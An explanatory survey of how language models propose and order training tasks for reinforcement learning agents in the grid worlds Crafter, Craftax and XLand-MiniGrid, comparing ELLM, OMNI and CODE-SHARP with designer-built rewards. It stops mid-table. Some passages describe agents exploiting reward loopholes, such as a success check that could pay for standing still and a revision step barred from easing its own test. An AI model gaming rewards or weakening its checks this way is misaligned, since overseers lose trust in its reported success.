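# Skill discovery by language models in Craftax and other grid worlds, compared with human-designed curricula

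## What are these games, and what counts as a human-designed curriculum?

In machine learning, a curriculum is the choice and order of a program's training tasks. People have mostly designed curricula for game-playing programs by hand. Researchers now also have language models, the large pretrained text models behind chatbots, invent the tasks and choose their order. The question is whether a language model can decide what is worth learning in a game as well as the people who designed the game.

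Much of the evidence comes from a few grid worlds, which are games on a board of square tiles where the player moves one tile at a time. Crafter and its successor Craftax are survival games with a list of goals their designers chose. XLand-MiniGrid is a puzzle world with no such list.

### Learning from reward

The player in these experiments is an agent, a small neural network that is separate from the language model and starts with no knowledge of the game. It learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation (the nearby tiles, its inventory and its health), takes an action, and receives a reward, which is usually zero. An episode is one play-through, which starts in a new world and ends when the agent dies or time runs out. The return is the total reward in one episode. The policy is the rule that turns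 an observation into a probability for each possible action, and training adjusts the network to increase the return.

Nearly all the agents here train with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. In each round, the current policy plays many copies of the game at once. A second network output, the value function, predicts the reward still to come from each situation. PPO then makes actions more probable if they turned out better than predicted, and less probable if they turned out worse. It removes the incentive to change a probability beyond a set limit in one round, which keeps a lucky batch from ruining a policy that already works. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) give typical settings in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, with 1,024 copies of the game and 64 steps in each, or 65,536 steps of play per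 round.

PPO can only reinforce what the agent happens to do. If the reward comes at the end of a long chain of actions that random play never completes, every attempt earns nothing and the agent doesn't improve. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) demonstrate this in Craftax in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*. They replaced the game's own reward with one point for placing a furnace and trained agents on that goal alone. After about 1.5 billion steps, the success rate (the share of episodes in which the agent meets the goal) was zero. It was also zero for three other goals, including gathering 64 pieces of wood.

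Researchers can train one network on many tasks by using a goal-conditioned agent, whose policy has an extra input that identifies the current goal. The same network can then gather wood in one episode and hunt a skeleton in the next. Pappalardo and colleagues create this input by converting a written description of the goal into a vector of numbers. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 67 on/off values, one for each goal on Craftax's list.

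### Crafter and Craftax-Classic

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. Each episode takes place on a new map of 64 by 64 tiles with grassland, forest, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent sees only an area nine tiles wide and seven high, and it can choose from 17 actions. Food, water and rest run down over time, and once any of them reaches zero the agent starts to lose health. Zombies and skeletons also damage the agent, and lava kills it. An episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

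Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting a sapling, defeating a zombie or waking up after sleep. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each one in an episode. It also loses 0.1 points for every unit of health lost and gains 0.1 for every unit recovered. This is the game's native reward, meaning the reward its designer built in.

Many achievements have prerequisites. The longest chain leads to the diamond. *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) counts as many as nine earlier tasks: collect wood, place a table, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, mine coal, place a furnace, mine iron, and make an iron pickaxe. Several of these need more than one unit of material, so the agent has to repeat the early steps. It also has to stay alive throughout.

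The original game was slow, so Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Craftax*, rewrote it to run entirely on graphics processors, which made it up to 250 times faster. They called this version Craftax-Classic. The rules are almost the same; the main changes are a fixed cap on the number of creatures at any one time and slightly different map generation. At that speed, a PPO agent could play a billion steps in under an hour, and it averaged about 90% of the maximum return.

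Matthews and colleagues treat the game as nearly solved on that basis, which is fair for the average but misleading for the hardest items on the list. Naderi and colleagues trained one plain PPO agent on the native reward for 100 billion steps. After 100 million steps, it mined stone in 97.4% of episodes and a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond figure rose to 14.9% at a billion steps and 41.7% at 100 billion. Over the same three points, the figure for eating a home-grown plant, which requires guarding a sapling until it ripens, rose from 0.0% to 3.3% to 52.8%. Results on Craftax-Classic are therefore hard to interpret without the number of training steps.

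### Full Craftax

Because plain PPO came so close on the small game, Matthews and colleagues built a much larger one, called simply Craftax. It has 43 actions and nine floors, which are separate maps stacked and joined by ladders. The surface resembles Craftax-Classic. Below it are the dungeon, the Gnomish Mines, sewers, vaults, troll mines, a fire realm, an ice realm and a graveyard with a final boss. There are 19 kinds of creature instead of three, along with bows, armour, spells and enchantments. Potions come in six colours, and the game reshuffles their effects every episode, so the agent has to drink them to learn what they do. One of the designers, who knew every rule and could pause before each move, needed about five hours of play before first completing every achievement in a single run.

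The designers' first version of the reward paid one point per achievement, as in Crafter. Agents that went down into the dungeon usually died quickly, and they learned to stay out of it. Matthews and colleagues then sorted the achievements into four classes and paid more for the harder ones:

| Class | Examples | Achievements | Reward each | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | collect wood, make a torch | 25 | 1 | 25 |
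| Intermediate | enter the dungeon, make iron armour | 18 | 3 | 54 |
| Advanced | enter the sewers, learn the fireball spell | 15 | 5 | 75 |
| Very advanced | enter the ice realm, defeat the necromancer | 9 | 8 | 72 |
| All | | 67 | | 226 |

The maximum return is 25×1 + 18×3 + 15×5 + 9×8 = 226, excluding the small health term carried over from Crafter. (The main text of *Craftax* gives 65 achievements, but its full list has 67, which add up to 226 points.) All 22 Craftax-Classic achievements are in the basic class, so an agent that earned only those would collect less than a tenth of the points available in Craftax.

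The weights reflect the designers' judgement about difficulty, and they affect what agents learn to do. In the designers' tests, the strongest agents became worse at defeating zombies as training went on, because zombies live only on the surface and the agents had learned that going underground earns more reward. None of the methods tried in 2024, including several that reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar situations, made real progress into the Gnomish Mines, and training for ten billion steps barely helped.

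### XLand-MiniGrid

In both versions of Craftax the rules are fixed, so a wooden pickaxe always mines stone. In XLand-MiniGrid, by Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), the rules can vary. Its worlds are rooms of coloured shapes, and a set of production rules determines what happens when shapes meet. One rule might turn a blue pyramid and a purple square into a red circle when they are on neighbouring tiles. A task might then require that red circle to end up beside a green one. In the standard set-up, the agent sees neither the rules nor the goal and has to work them out by experiment.

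An agent's experiments can make a task permanently impossible, because each object exists only once and the task generator adds decoy rules that use up needed objects and produce nothing useful. In Nikulin and colleagues' example, this happens if the agent puts the purple square beside the yellow circle. The agent has six actions (move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up, put down, toggle) and can hold one object at a time. Every combination here requires carrying one object across the room to another, whereas crafting an iron pickaxe in Craftax takes a single action once the materials and workstations are in place.

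Bornemann and colleagues use a three-room version with up to 20 objects and two locked doors, and draw new interaction rules for each episode. A single object can fall under as many as 36 different rules. A memorised recipe is useless here, so a skill has to adapt its steps to each episode's rules. This version also has no built-in list of achievements, so the team had to write one, with 18 objects to pick up, ten of them out of reach at the start, and two doors to unlock. That list is also a human standard, but a weaker one than a list that predates the method, because the people who wrote it were testing the method.

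### Skills, archives and the choice of what to practise

In this literature, a skill is a behaviour that a goal-conditioned agent can carry out on command and whose success a program can check, such as getting a stone pickaxe into the inventory. Any achievement can serve as a skill, but skills can be much more specific than achievements. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists nine separate Craftax-Classic goals for wood alone, from holding one piece to holding nine. A long list of goals doesn't mean the agent learns the harder ones. After a billion steps, the agent in that work met the nine-wood goal in 98% of attempts and the iron-pickaxe goal in none.

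An archive is the growing store of what a system has generated and kept. In CODE-SHARP, a language model writes each skill as a short program, and the archive holds these skills. In DiCode, presented in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), a language model writes variants of the game for practice, and the archive holds these variants.

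The curriculum then has to pick from the archive, and two simple measurements do much of that work. One is learning progress, the change in success rate over recent training:

$$\text{learning progress} = p_{\text{now}} - p_{\text{earlier}}$$

A task that went from 30% to 38% has a learning progress of 0.08. The other is the learnability score, which needs only the current success rate p:

$$\text{learnability} = p(1-p)$$

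The score, p(1 − p), is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 0.09 at p = 0.1, peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5, and falls back to 0.09 at p = 0.9. At the peak, successes and failures are equally common, so the training algorithm has plenty of both to compare. The score is zero on tasks the agent always fails or always passes.

Each measurement has a known flaw. Mitsides and colleagues, who use the learnability score, point out that a task decided by luck can stay near p = 0.5 indefinitely and keep the top score, even though the agent learns nothing from it. Learning progress would reveal such a task, because the task's success rate doesn't change. But learning progress measures only past improvement and is noisy, because it depends on the difference between two estimates.

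On a task the agent has never solved, p is zero, so learning progress and learnability are both zero. Placing a furnace when the agent is one step away from doing so therefore gets the same score as defeating a necromancer eight floors down. Anyone who has read the rules can tell these tasks apart, and this is the main opportunity for a language model to help. Pappalardo and colleagues argue formally that the full value of practising a task includes its effect on other tasks and on what the agent can learn afterwards, which a record of past success on that one task doesn't measure.

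### Adding up success rates

Once training ends, an agent has a success rate for each achievement, and there are several ways to reduce them to one number. Hafner's Crafter score is a geometric mean. With N achievements and success rates s₁ to s_N in percent,

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1$$

Because of the logarithm, the first few percentage points of a success rate add the most to the score. Raising the diamond's rate from 0% to 1% adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the sum inside the brackets, while raising wood's from 90% to 95% adds about 0.05. Hafner chose the formula because occasionally collecting a diamond is more significant than collecting wood slightly more reliably. Adding 1 inside the logarithm prevents a single 0% success rate from making the whole score zero.

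The effect on comparisons is large. An agent that always completes half the achievements and never completes the others has the same plain average, 50%, as an agent that completes every achievement half the time, but the first gets a Crafter score of about 9 and the second gets 50. In Hafner's tests, human experts scored 50.5, PPO scored 4.6, and random play scored 1.6.

Scores from Hafner's protocol are also not directly comparable with those from most later work, even though both use the same formula. Hafner's protocol allows one million training steps and computes success over all training episodes, including the early ones, when the agent has learned little. Most later work trains for a hundred million steps or more and tests the finished agent on new worlds.

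### Three human yardsticks

"Human-designed" covers three different things in these games, and a language model can match one without matching the others.

The simplest human-designed curriculum is the list of achievements, which records what the designers considered worth doing but sets no fixed schedule for practising it. Comparing a language model's skills with the list tests whether the model arrives at goals that people also find meaningful. The comparison doesn't count good skills that the designers never thought of.

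The native reward gives points for the list of achievements, and an agent can train on it directly with no separate curriculum. It is a stronger baseline than it looks because it rewards the intermediate steps. Naderi and colleagues' agent, trained on the native reward of Craftax-Classic, placed a furnace in 72.7% of episodes after ten million steps. In Pappalardo and colleagues' Craftax set-up, agents rewarded only for the furnace never succeeded, even with 150 times as much training. The two experiments used different networks, so the ratio is not exact, but it is hard to doubt that points for wood, table, pickaxe and stone already act as a curriculum.

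The native reward has design faults too. Naderi and colleagues found that 69.0% of 10,000 test episodes ended with the agent walking into lava. Once the agent had completed most achievements, the health term was almost the only reward left. Losing a health point lowered the return slightly more than regaining it later raised it, because PPO here discounts future rewards. Death by lava carried no penalty, and when the researchers subtracted two points for dying, the behaviour stopped and the agent got markedly better at diamonds and plants. An agent trained on another reward may therefore outperform one trained on the native reward partly because of such a flaw.

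The third point of comparison is a task schedule that people write as rules. Zhu and colleagues built one for full Craftax without a language model, starting from 147 base tasks that cover crafting recipes, entry to each floor and the remaining achievements. Explicit rules determine when a task opens, how hard it is and how much practice it gets. One rule withholds the deeper floors until the agent has had some success reaching the floors above. The learnability score p(1−p) is one factor in choosing among the open tasks. Many tasks start partway through the game, with equipment and progress from earlier episodes. Agents receive the native reward plus a bonus for completing the current task. Comparing this schedule with native reward alone therefore tests what expert choices of task, starting point and difficulty add, and provides a baseline for a language model that makes the same choices.

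## How can a language model define a skill that an agent can learn?

A language model can quickly suggest a sensible next task, such as collecting iron, but an agent needs a reward to learn it. A program therefore has to check after every step whether the agent has just collected iron. The task also has to be achievable for the agent. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers built three systems that turn a language model's suggestions into trainable skills, and each later system addresses specific failures in the one before.

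### ELLM: reward for following suggestions

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), whose agent explores Crafter without the native reward. Earlier methods for this setting rewarded an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Du and colleagues objected that a complicated world has unlimited useless novelty, such as the movement of leaves on a tree. Text written by people offers better guidance, since people write about chopping trees much more often than about drinking them.

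ELLM runs the same cycle at every step of play. A hand-written program called a captioner first describes the situation in words: the objects in view, the inventory, and whether the agent is hungry or otherwise weak. Codex, an OpenAI language model, receives this caption along with a list of permitted verbs and two worked examples. It returns a few goals, such as "drink water" or "attack cow". The agent then acts, and a second captioner describes the action. A smaller language model converts the goals and the description into vectors, and ELLM compares them by cosine similarity, written Δ, which is close to 1 when two phrases mean nearly the same thing. With suggestions g₁ to g_k, the reward is

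$$r = \begin{cases}\max_i \Delta(\text{caption of the action},\, g_i) & \text{if this exceeds a threshold } T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each goal pays only once per episode. When Du and colleagues removed that limit, the agent just repeated a small set of easy goals.

The experiment used a modified version of Crafter that is harder to explore. In the original game, a single "do" action chops a tree, attacks a zombie or drinks water, depending on what the agent faces. The modified version replaces this action with verb-noun pairs, which gives the agent 260 actions instead of 17. Many of these are meaningless, such as "drink furnace". To make training easier, the modified version also requires one piece of wood for a crafting table instead of two and makes the agent's attacks stronger.

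Agents trained on ELLM's reward completed about six achievements per episode, compared with fewer than three for agents rewarded only for novelty and about nine for agents rewarded from a hand-coded list of sensible goals. The language model therefore provided much of the benefit of the human list, though some of this benefit came from the prompt, whose worked examples already contained six of the ten sensible actions for which the agent earned reward. In a preliminary test with a much shorter example, the share of sensible suggestions fell from 64.9% to 34.1%, but the agents explored about as well.

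ELLM's weak point was matching goals described in words to events in the game. In the main experiment, 32.4% of the rewards went to goals that defied common sense, such as mining grass. ELLM counted a goal as met if the agent tried the right action in front of the right object, so an agent without a pickaxe could earn the reward for mining stone without getting any stone. Du and colleagues also trained a captioner partly on human descriptions, which caused other errors. When an agent chopped a tree, the captioner often rewarded it for chopping grass as well, because the two phrases share a word. An agent that chopped grass never got the reward for it, because people had described the result (a sapling) and not the action.

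Codex also never suggested making a wooden pickaxe. Stone, coal, iron and diamonds all depend on that tool, so this omission cut the agent off from most of the game. The prompt couldn't correct this because it described only the current scene, not what the agent had already learned. ELLM also needs many queries because the captions change constantly. Du and colleagues estimated that the queries for one run of five million steps would take 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars, so they stored and reused answers. Later Crafter work still kept the basic arrangement. In *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), each query contains a caption and a request for five goals.

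### OMNI: ignoring tasks that are learnable but trivial

If a curriculum records the agent's success on every task, it can favour tasks with high learning progress. But once an agent can collect one piece of wood, it can learn to collect two, then three, and each of these tasks shows real learning progress. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem that such tasks never run out. It gives the example of a household robot that spends its life learning to rearrange silverware in slightly new ways.

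Zhang and colleagues use a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, rather than a formula such as distance from earlier tasks. They argue that agents exploit such formulas, for instance by producing many outcomes that differ only superficially. They reason that a language model can make this judgement because people constantly write about what they find interesting or dull, and language models train on that writing.

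OMNI starts from a refined version of learning progress. It first corrects each success rate t for what random play achieves:

$$t_{\text{norm}} = \frac{t - t_{\text{random}}}{1 - t_{\text{random}}}$$

It then keeps two running averages of the corrected rate, one that reacts quickly and one that lags behind, and measures the gap between them:

$$LP = \left|f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})\right|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{p + 0.1\,(1-2p)}$$

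The function f magnifies changes at low success rates. A gap between 10% and 20% counts as 0.19, while one between 80% and 90% counts as only 0.015. Because the absolute value is used, a task the agent is forgetting also gets more practice.

The language model (GPT-3 in the Crafter experiment) then sorts the tasks into interesting and boring. OMNI marks the task with the highest success rate as interesting and asks the model which of the remaining tasks are boring by comparison. It repeats this until every task has a label. For example, if the agent's best task is collecting wood, OMNI marks it as interesting, and the model should mark collecting two to ten pieces as boring. OMNI multiplies the practice weight of each boring task by 0.001, which nearly removes it from training.

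To test this, Zhang and colleagues removed hunger and enemies from Crafter and kept the 15 achievements unrelated to survival. They added 90 boring tasks, which repeated an action a set number of times, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed, to represent tasks too hard to attempt yet. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, and a task counted as learned at a success rate of 20%. The figures are medians over ten runs.

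| How the curriculum chose tasks | Tasks learned, of 1,128 | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 78% |

OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks, roughly 68 compared with 46, although they hardly practised them. This is probably because an agent has to gather several pieces of wood and stone before it can make an iron tool.

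The experiment is weaker evidence that GPT-3 can judge what is interesting than the table might suggest. The researchers decided which tasks were boring, and all three worked examples in the prompt labelled repeats of a mastered task as uninteresting. GPT-3 only had to extend that pattern, and a one-line rule against numerical repeats would have separated the two groups just as well. OMNI also beat the other curricula when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones, or the same tasks under different names. This is better evidence of judgement, though people still chose which tasks counted as boring.

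People had also written every task and every success check. For an open-ended setting, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write both. In AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 described each task as a sequence of states that a program can check. In the potato-slicing task, for example, the potato must come into view, then the knife, and then the potato must be sliced. Over a million steps, agents learned 13 such tasks, compared with two when the curriculum added random tasks and used learning progress alone.

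A state check is much better than comparing captions because it depends on what happened, not on the wording. Bornemann and colleagues use this form of OMNI as a baseline in their 2026 comparison on Craftax-Classic and XLand-MiniGrid. The agent earns the task reward only after passing every check in the right order. On a long task, this causes the same problem as with the furnace, where agents rewarded for one distant result never reached it. A fixed sequence also can't adjust when materials run out halfway or when the recipe changes between episodes, as it does in XLand-MiniGrid.

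### A skill that contains its own prerequisites

CODE-SHARP keeps the idea of checking success in code and changes what surrounds the check. Its skills, called SHARPs (Skills as Hierarchical Reward Programs), are short Python programs with two parts. One part is the success condition φ, which compares the game's current state with its previous state and returns yes or no. The other is an ordered list of pairs:

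$$(c_1, u_1),\ (c_2, u_2),\ \ldots,\ (c_m, u_m)$$

Each cᵢ is a condition that must hold before the agent attempts the skill, and uᵢ is the prerequisite, an existing skill that the agent should carry out if cᵢ fails. To mine stone, for example, the agent must have a pickaxe and be near stone. If it has no pickaxe, it should craft a wooden one, and if it isn't near stone, it should look for some. A new skill can only have skills already in the archive as prerequisites, so the prerequisites never form a loop, and every chain of them ends at a skill that has none, such as finding a tree.

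In each episode, the curriculum picks a target skill. A recursive function, which Bornemann and colleagues call the transition operator, then works out what the agent should do right now. For a skill σ in state s, it is

$$\mathcal{T}(\sigma, s) = \begin{cases}\mathcal{T}(u_i, s) & \text{where } c_i \text{ is the first condition that fails in } s\\ \sigma & \text{if every condition holds}\end{cases}$$

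The operator checks the target skill's conditions in order. At the first condition that fails, it moves to the matching prerequisite skill and checks that skill's conditions in the same way. The first skill it reaches whose conditions all hold becomes the active skill. The search repeats at every game step, so the active skill can change whenever the state does.

The agent's network receives the state and a vector encoding the active skill's name, but not the target. The agent earns a reward each time it meets the active skill's success condition, so it is rewarded for every skill on the way to the target. The operator is ordinary code, so no language model runs while the agent plays. This avoids the constant queries that ELLM requires.

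### From an empty inventory to a stone pickaxe

The seven skills below come from an archive that CODE-SHARP produced in full Craftax, and together they are enough to make a stone pickaxe. "Near" generally means within two tiles.

| Skill | Succeeds when the agent | Conditions in order, with the prerequisite for each |
|---|---|---|
| FindTree | is near a tree | none |
| MineWood | has wood | near a tree (FindTree) |
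| PlaceCraftingTable | is near a table | at least 2 wood (MineWood) |
| CraftWoodPickaxe | has a pickaxe | at least 1 wood (MineWood); near a table (PlaceCraftingTable) |
| FindStone | is near stone | none |
| MineStone | has stone | has a pickaxe (CraftWoodPickaxe); near stone (FindStone) |
| CraftStonePickaxe | has a stone pickaxe | at least 1 wood (MineWood); at least 1 stone (MineStone); near a table (PlaceCraftingTable) |

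A table requires two pieces of wood, a wooden pickaxe requires one, and a stone pickaxe requires one piece of wood and one of stone. Suppose the target is CraftStonePickaxe and the agent starts with nothing, some distance from the nearest tree. The operator checks the target's first condition, which is having at least one piece of wood. The agent has none, so the operator moves to MineWood. MineWood requires the agent to be near a tree, which it isn't, so the operator moves to FindTree, which has no conditions and becomes active.

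The rest of the episode goes as follows, if the trees, the table and the stone are only a few tiles apart:

| What has just happened | Wood | Stone | Active skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The episode starts | 0 | 0 | FindTree |
| The agent reaches a tree | 0 | 0 | MineWood |
| It collects wood | 1 | 0 | MineWood |
| It collects more wood | 2 | 0 | PlaceCraftingTable |
| It places a table | 0 | 0 | MineWood |
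| It collects wood | 1 | 0 | CraftWoodPickaxe |
| It makes a wooden pickaxe | 0 | 0 | MineWood |
| It collects wood | 1 | 0 | FindStone |
| It reaches stone | 1 | 0 | MineStone |
| It mines stone | 1 | 1 | CraftStonePickaxe |
| It makes a stone pickaxe | 0 | 0 | target complete |

The agent returns to gathering wood twice. Placing the table uses up both pieces, so the target's first condition fails again and the operator goes back to MineWood. The same thing happens after the agent makes the wooden pickaxe. The skill doesn't need a separate "now collect more wood" step, because the operator detects that the wood is gone.

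The same rule also works when the stone is far from the table. After mining, the agent has one piece of wood and one of stone, but no table nearby. A table needs two pieces of wood, so FindTree becomes the active skill. The agent collects one more piece of wood, builds a second table, collects another piece, and then makes the stone pickaxe. This takes six pieces of wood instead of four. If the agent passes its first table on the way to the trees, the condition for CraftStonePickaxe is met and that skill becomes active immediately.

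A success check that looks right can easily reward the wrong behaviour, and the table of skills may contain an example. The archive lists MineWood's success condition as having at least one piece of wood. In the third row of the episode, the agent already has one piece and needs a second. If the condition is taken literally, it would hold at every step, and the agent could collect rewards while standing still. Bornemann and colleagues' instructions to the language model are inconsistent on this point. The prompt for proposing skills calls for absolute amounts, while the prompt for writing the code calls for a change in resources since the previous step. The episode above is based on the assumption that the code checks for a change, which closes the loophole.

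### Why immediate prerequisites are enough

The language model had to write only three pairs to define the stone pickaxe in terms of earlier skills, but the episode has ten events after the start. Bornemann and colleagues measure this difference with a complexity score, which is one plus the scores of all the prerequisites in a skill's definition. FindTree scores 1, MineWood 2, PlaceCraftingTable 3, CraftWoodPickaxe 6 and MineStone 8, so CraftStonePickaxe scores 1 + 2 + 8 + 3 = 14.

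The model is less likely to make a mistake in a short list. If it got each entry right 95% of the time, for example, it would write three entries without a mistake 86% of the time and ten entries 60% of the time. Each entry in a full list is also harder to get right, because the model has to track how much wood remains after each use.

A fair objection to this arithmetic is that splitting the chain doesn't make it shorter. The stone pickaxe still depends on every skill beneath it, so a mistake in CraftWoodPickaxe would affect it too. But the agent has already practised making the wooden pickaxe by the time the model proposes the stone one, so an error there would probably have shown up as a low success rate. A correction to CraftWoodPickaxe also applies to every skill that uses it. With complete lists, the model would write out the same early steps for each new tool and could get them wrong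 each time.

Bornemann and colleagues tested the alternative directly by having a language model write a flat version of every SHARP that lists the entire sequence of earlier tasks. For mining stone, the flat version lists wood, then a table, then a wooden pickaxe, while the SHARP names only the pickaxe. Both versions had the same name and success condition, and the same trained agent carried them out. The flat versions contained more mistakes and did much worse. They also lacked the SHARP's check at every step, so the test can't separate the harm caused by mistakes in the lists from the harm caused by following a list rigidly, as Bornemann and colleagues acknowledge.

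The prompt also tells the model to put lasting conditions, such as owning a tool, before temporary ones, such as standing next to something, so that meeting a later condition doesn't undo an earlier one. If CraftStonePickaxe checked for the table first, the agent could build one, walk away to mine stone, and have to build another. Ordering can't prevent every reversal, though. In the example, wood comes before the table, but building the table uses up the wood, so the repeated check has to send the agent back for more.

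In XLand-MiniGrid, the recipes change between episodes. A red key, for instance, can come from any of 18 rules, but only one of them is in force in a given episode. A SHARP can handle this by including a separate pair for each rule. If a rule isn't in force, its condition counts as satisfied and the operator skips that pair, so one program covers all the possible recipes.

### How a skill gets into the archive

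CODE-SHARP adds skills in rounds. In each round, the language model writes ten proposals in pseudo-code, a structured outline of a program. Every request to the model includes the game's source code, the current archive, and earlier failed proposals. To keep the proposals varied, the system randomly draws a category for each one from a list written by people. The categories in the published archive include navigation, crafting, fighting and survival. The model then has to explain the game's rules, study the existing skills and their success rates, and propose a new skill in the assigned category.

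The prompt excludes skills that amount to a single basic action, such as turning left, because the agent could learn them by itself. It also excludes skills whose success condition accepts almost any object, because a skill like "pick up anything" is too vague to serve as a prerequisite. The prompt gives mining two pieces of wood as an example of a proposal that isn't new if the archive already has MineWood. OMNI left such cases to the model's judgment of what is interesting, whereas this prompt specifies how to treat them.

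A second request turns each outline into Python, and a third has the language model judge the proposals. The judging step follows *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a successor to OMNI in which a language model compares each finished task with the most similar ones in the archive. *OMNI-EPIC* argues that evaluating a good idea is often easier for a model than producing one. CODE-SHARP's judge selects at most two of the ten proposals. It checks whether the code is correct and names every prerequisite, whether the agent could learn the skill with what it can already do, and whether the skill differs enough from existing ones. The judge is allowed to overlook small gaps in position, such as a prerequisite that leaves the agent a step or two short of a door, because the agent can learn to cover the distance, but a missing key is grounds for rejection.

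The judge only reads code, so the final decision depends on an experiment. If a program fails to run, the model gets the error message and up to three chances to fix it. CODE-SHARP then makes a copy of the agent and trains it for a short time on the whole archive plus the new candidates. A candidate enters the archive if the copy's success rate on it rises by more than 0.05:

$$\rho_{\text{final}} - \rho_{\text{initial}} > 0.05$$

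The threshold is low enough for slow, difficult skills to pass, but high enough that a few lucky successes don't count. It excludes skills the agent can't begin to learn, which show no gain, and skills it already performs 97% of the time, which have little room to improve. Learning progress here determines which skills exist, whereas OMNI uses it to decide how often the agent practises them.

Prerequisites also help with tasks the agent has never completed, where learning progress alone gives no guidance. In CODE-SHARP's archive, the furnace skill's only condition is having stone. The operator takes the agent through wood, table, pickaxe and stone, all of which it has practised, so it only has to learn to place the furnace. If the agent can reliably get stone, it should sometimes place the furnace by accident, which gives PPO a success to reinforce.

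The gate still can't distinguish an impossible skill from one proposed too early. Both go on the list of failed proposals, which the prompt tells the model to use for inspiration without submitting the same skill again. A good skill proposed before the agent is ready might therefore be proposed again only in altered form, or not at all, which is a milder version of the missing pickaxe problem in ELLM.

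### Repairing a skill without retraining

A skill can pass the gate and still have a poor list of prerequisites. CODE-SHARP therefore picks one skill to revise each round, with probability proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the skill's success rate. A skill that succeeds 20% of the time is four times as likely to be picked as one that succeeds 80%.

The language model writes five altered versions of the skill, following one of four instructions for each: add or replace prerequisites, improve the order, remove a distracting condition, or adjust a number. Adjusting a number could fix a skill that repeatedly sends the agent back for wood, by having it collect enough the first time. In one run, the skill for killing an orc warrior in the dungeon sent the agent down the ladder before it had made a stone sword, so it had to go back up to make one. A revision put the sword first, and the success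 rate rose.

These trials take little compute because the agent needs no further training. Its network receives the name of the active skill but not the target that led to it, so if a revision changes the route, the agent carries out familiar skills in a new order. CODE-SHARP runs the unchanged agent on all five versions at once and keeps the best one if it beats the original.

Revisions may not change a skill's success condition. Otherwise, the easiest way to raise the success rate would be to make the test easier, and the comparison would favor revisions that did so. The drawback is that revisions can't correct a faulty test. If a program counts an enemy's disappearance as its death, rearranging the prerequisites won't fix the error.

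### Choosing what the agent practises

CODE-SHARP picks the first target of each episode at random from the archive. When the agent completes the target, or goes 200 steps without progress on the active skill, the system picks another. The game continues from the same state, so the agent keeps what it has gathered.

The choice of the next target takes advantage of that. An agent that has just mined iron for the first time is in a rare position, and sending it off to find a cow would waste the opportunity. CODE-SHARP gives each skill j the weight

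$$B_j = \prod_{k \in K_j} \frac{1}{\rho_k + \epsilon}$$

where K_j contains the prerequisites of j whose conditions already hold, ρ_k is the success rate of each of these prerequisites, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the agent succeeds at mining iron 5% of the time and coal 50% of the time, and now has both. A skill that needs the two gets a weight of about 1/(0.05 × 0.5) = 40 from them. A skill that needs only wood, which the agent almost always manages to collect, gets a weight of about 1. The iron tool is then about forty times as likely to be the next target. Skills whose success condition already holds get no weight, since the agent would complete them without doing anything.

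Hard skills need extra help for another reason. If the curriculum picked the iron pickaxe more often, every attempt would take the agent through wood, table and stone again, so the easy skills would gain just as much practice. CODE-SHARP raises the pay instead:

$$r_i = \min\left(\frac{1}{\rho_i + \epsilon},\ 10\right)$$

The reward for completing a skill is about 1 if the agent always succeeds, about 2 if it succeeds half the time, and close to 10 if it succeeds in 10% of attempts or fewer. Without the limit, the reward for a skill with a 1% success rate would be nearly 100, and a single lucky success could dominate a round of training. Craftax's native reward is also larger for harder achievements, but its designers fixed the amounts in advance. CODE-SHARP sets them from the agent's past success rate, so a skill's reward falls as the agent gets better at it.

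Bornemann and colleagues tested these training choices by removing them one after another while keeping the archive fixed. They evaluated the agents on four long tasks in full Craftax, scored by the geometric mean of success on each stage. The complete method scored 50.6. The score fell to 31.9 without the preference for rare opportunities, to 21.2 when they also removed the adjusted rewards, and to 13.5 when they also ended each episode after a single target. Because the removals were cumulative, these scores don't isolate the effect of each choice. But they do show that a good archive isn't enough, since the way the agent practised the same skills, with the same success checks, made nearly a fourfold difference.

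## Do the discovered skills match human goals and rewards?

CODE-SHARP's checks do not ensure that people would care about the skills in its archive, so Bornemann and colleagues gave the trained agents goals that people had chosen. In Craftax-Classic, they used the designers' list of 22 achievements and compared CODE-SHARP with ELLM and OMNI. In full Craftax, they set four long tasks and compared CODE-SHARP's agents with agents trained on the native reward.

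### The list of 22 achievements

Every agent in the Craftax-Classic comparison trained for 100 million steps without the game's native reward, and each system had five runs. CODE-SHARP and OMNI had 25 rounds to propose skills, using Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model Alibaba released in 2025. The researchers removed references to achievements from the prompt so the model couldn't just copy them.

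ELLM was at a disadvantage because the researchers, to save on queries, reused the stored answers that Du and colleagues had published, which presumably came from Codex, a much older model.

In the test, the agent attempted one achievement at a time. The table shows its success rate in percent. CODE-FRP is the same trained agent following the flat versions of the SHARPs.

| Achievement | CODE-SHARP | CODE-FRP | OMNI | ELLM |
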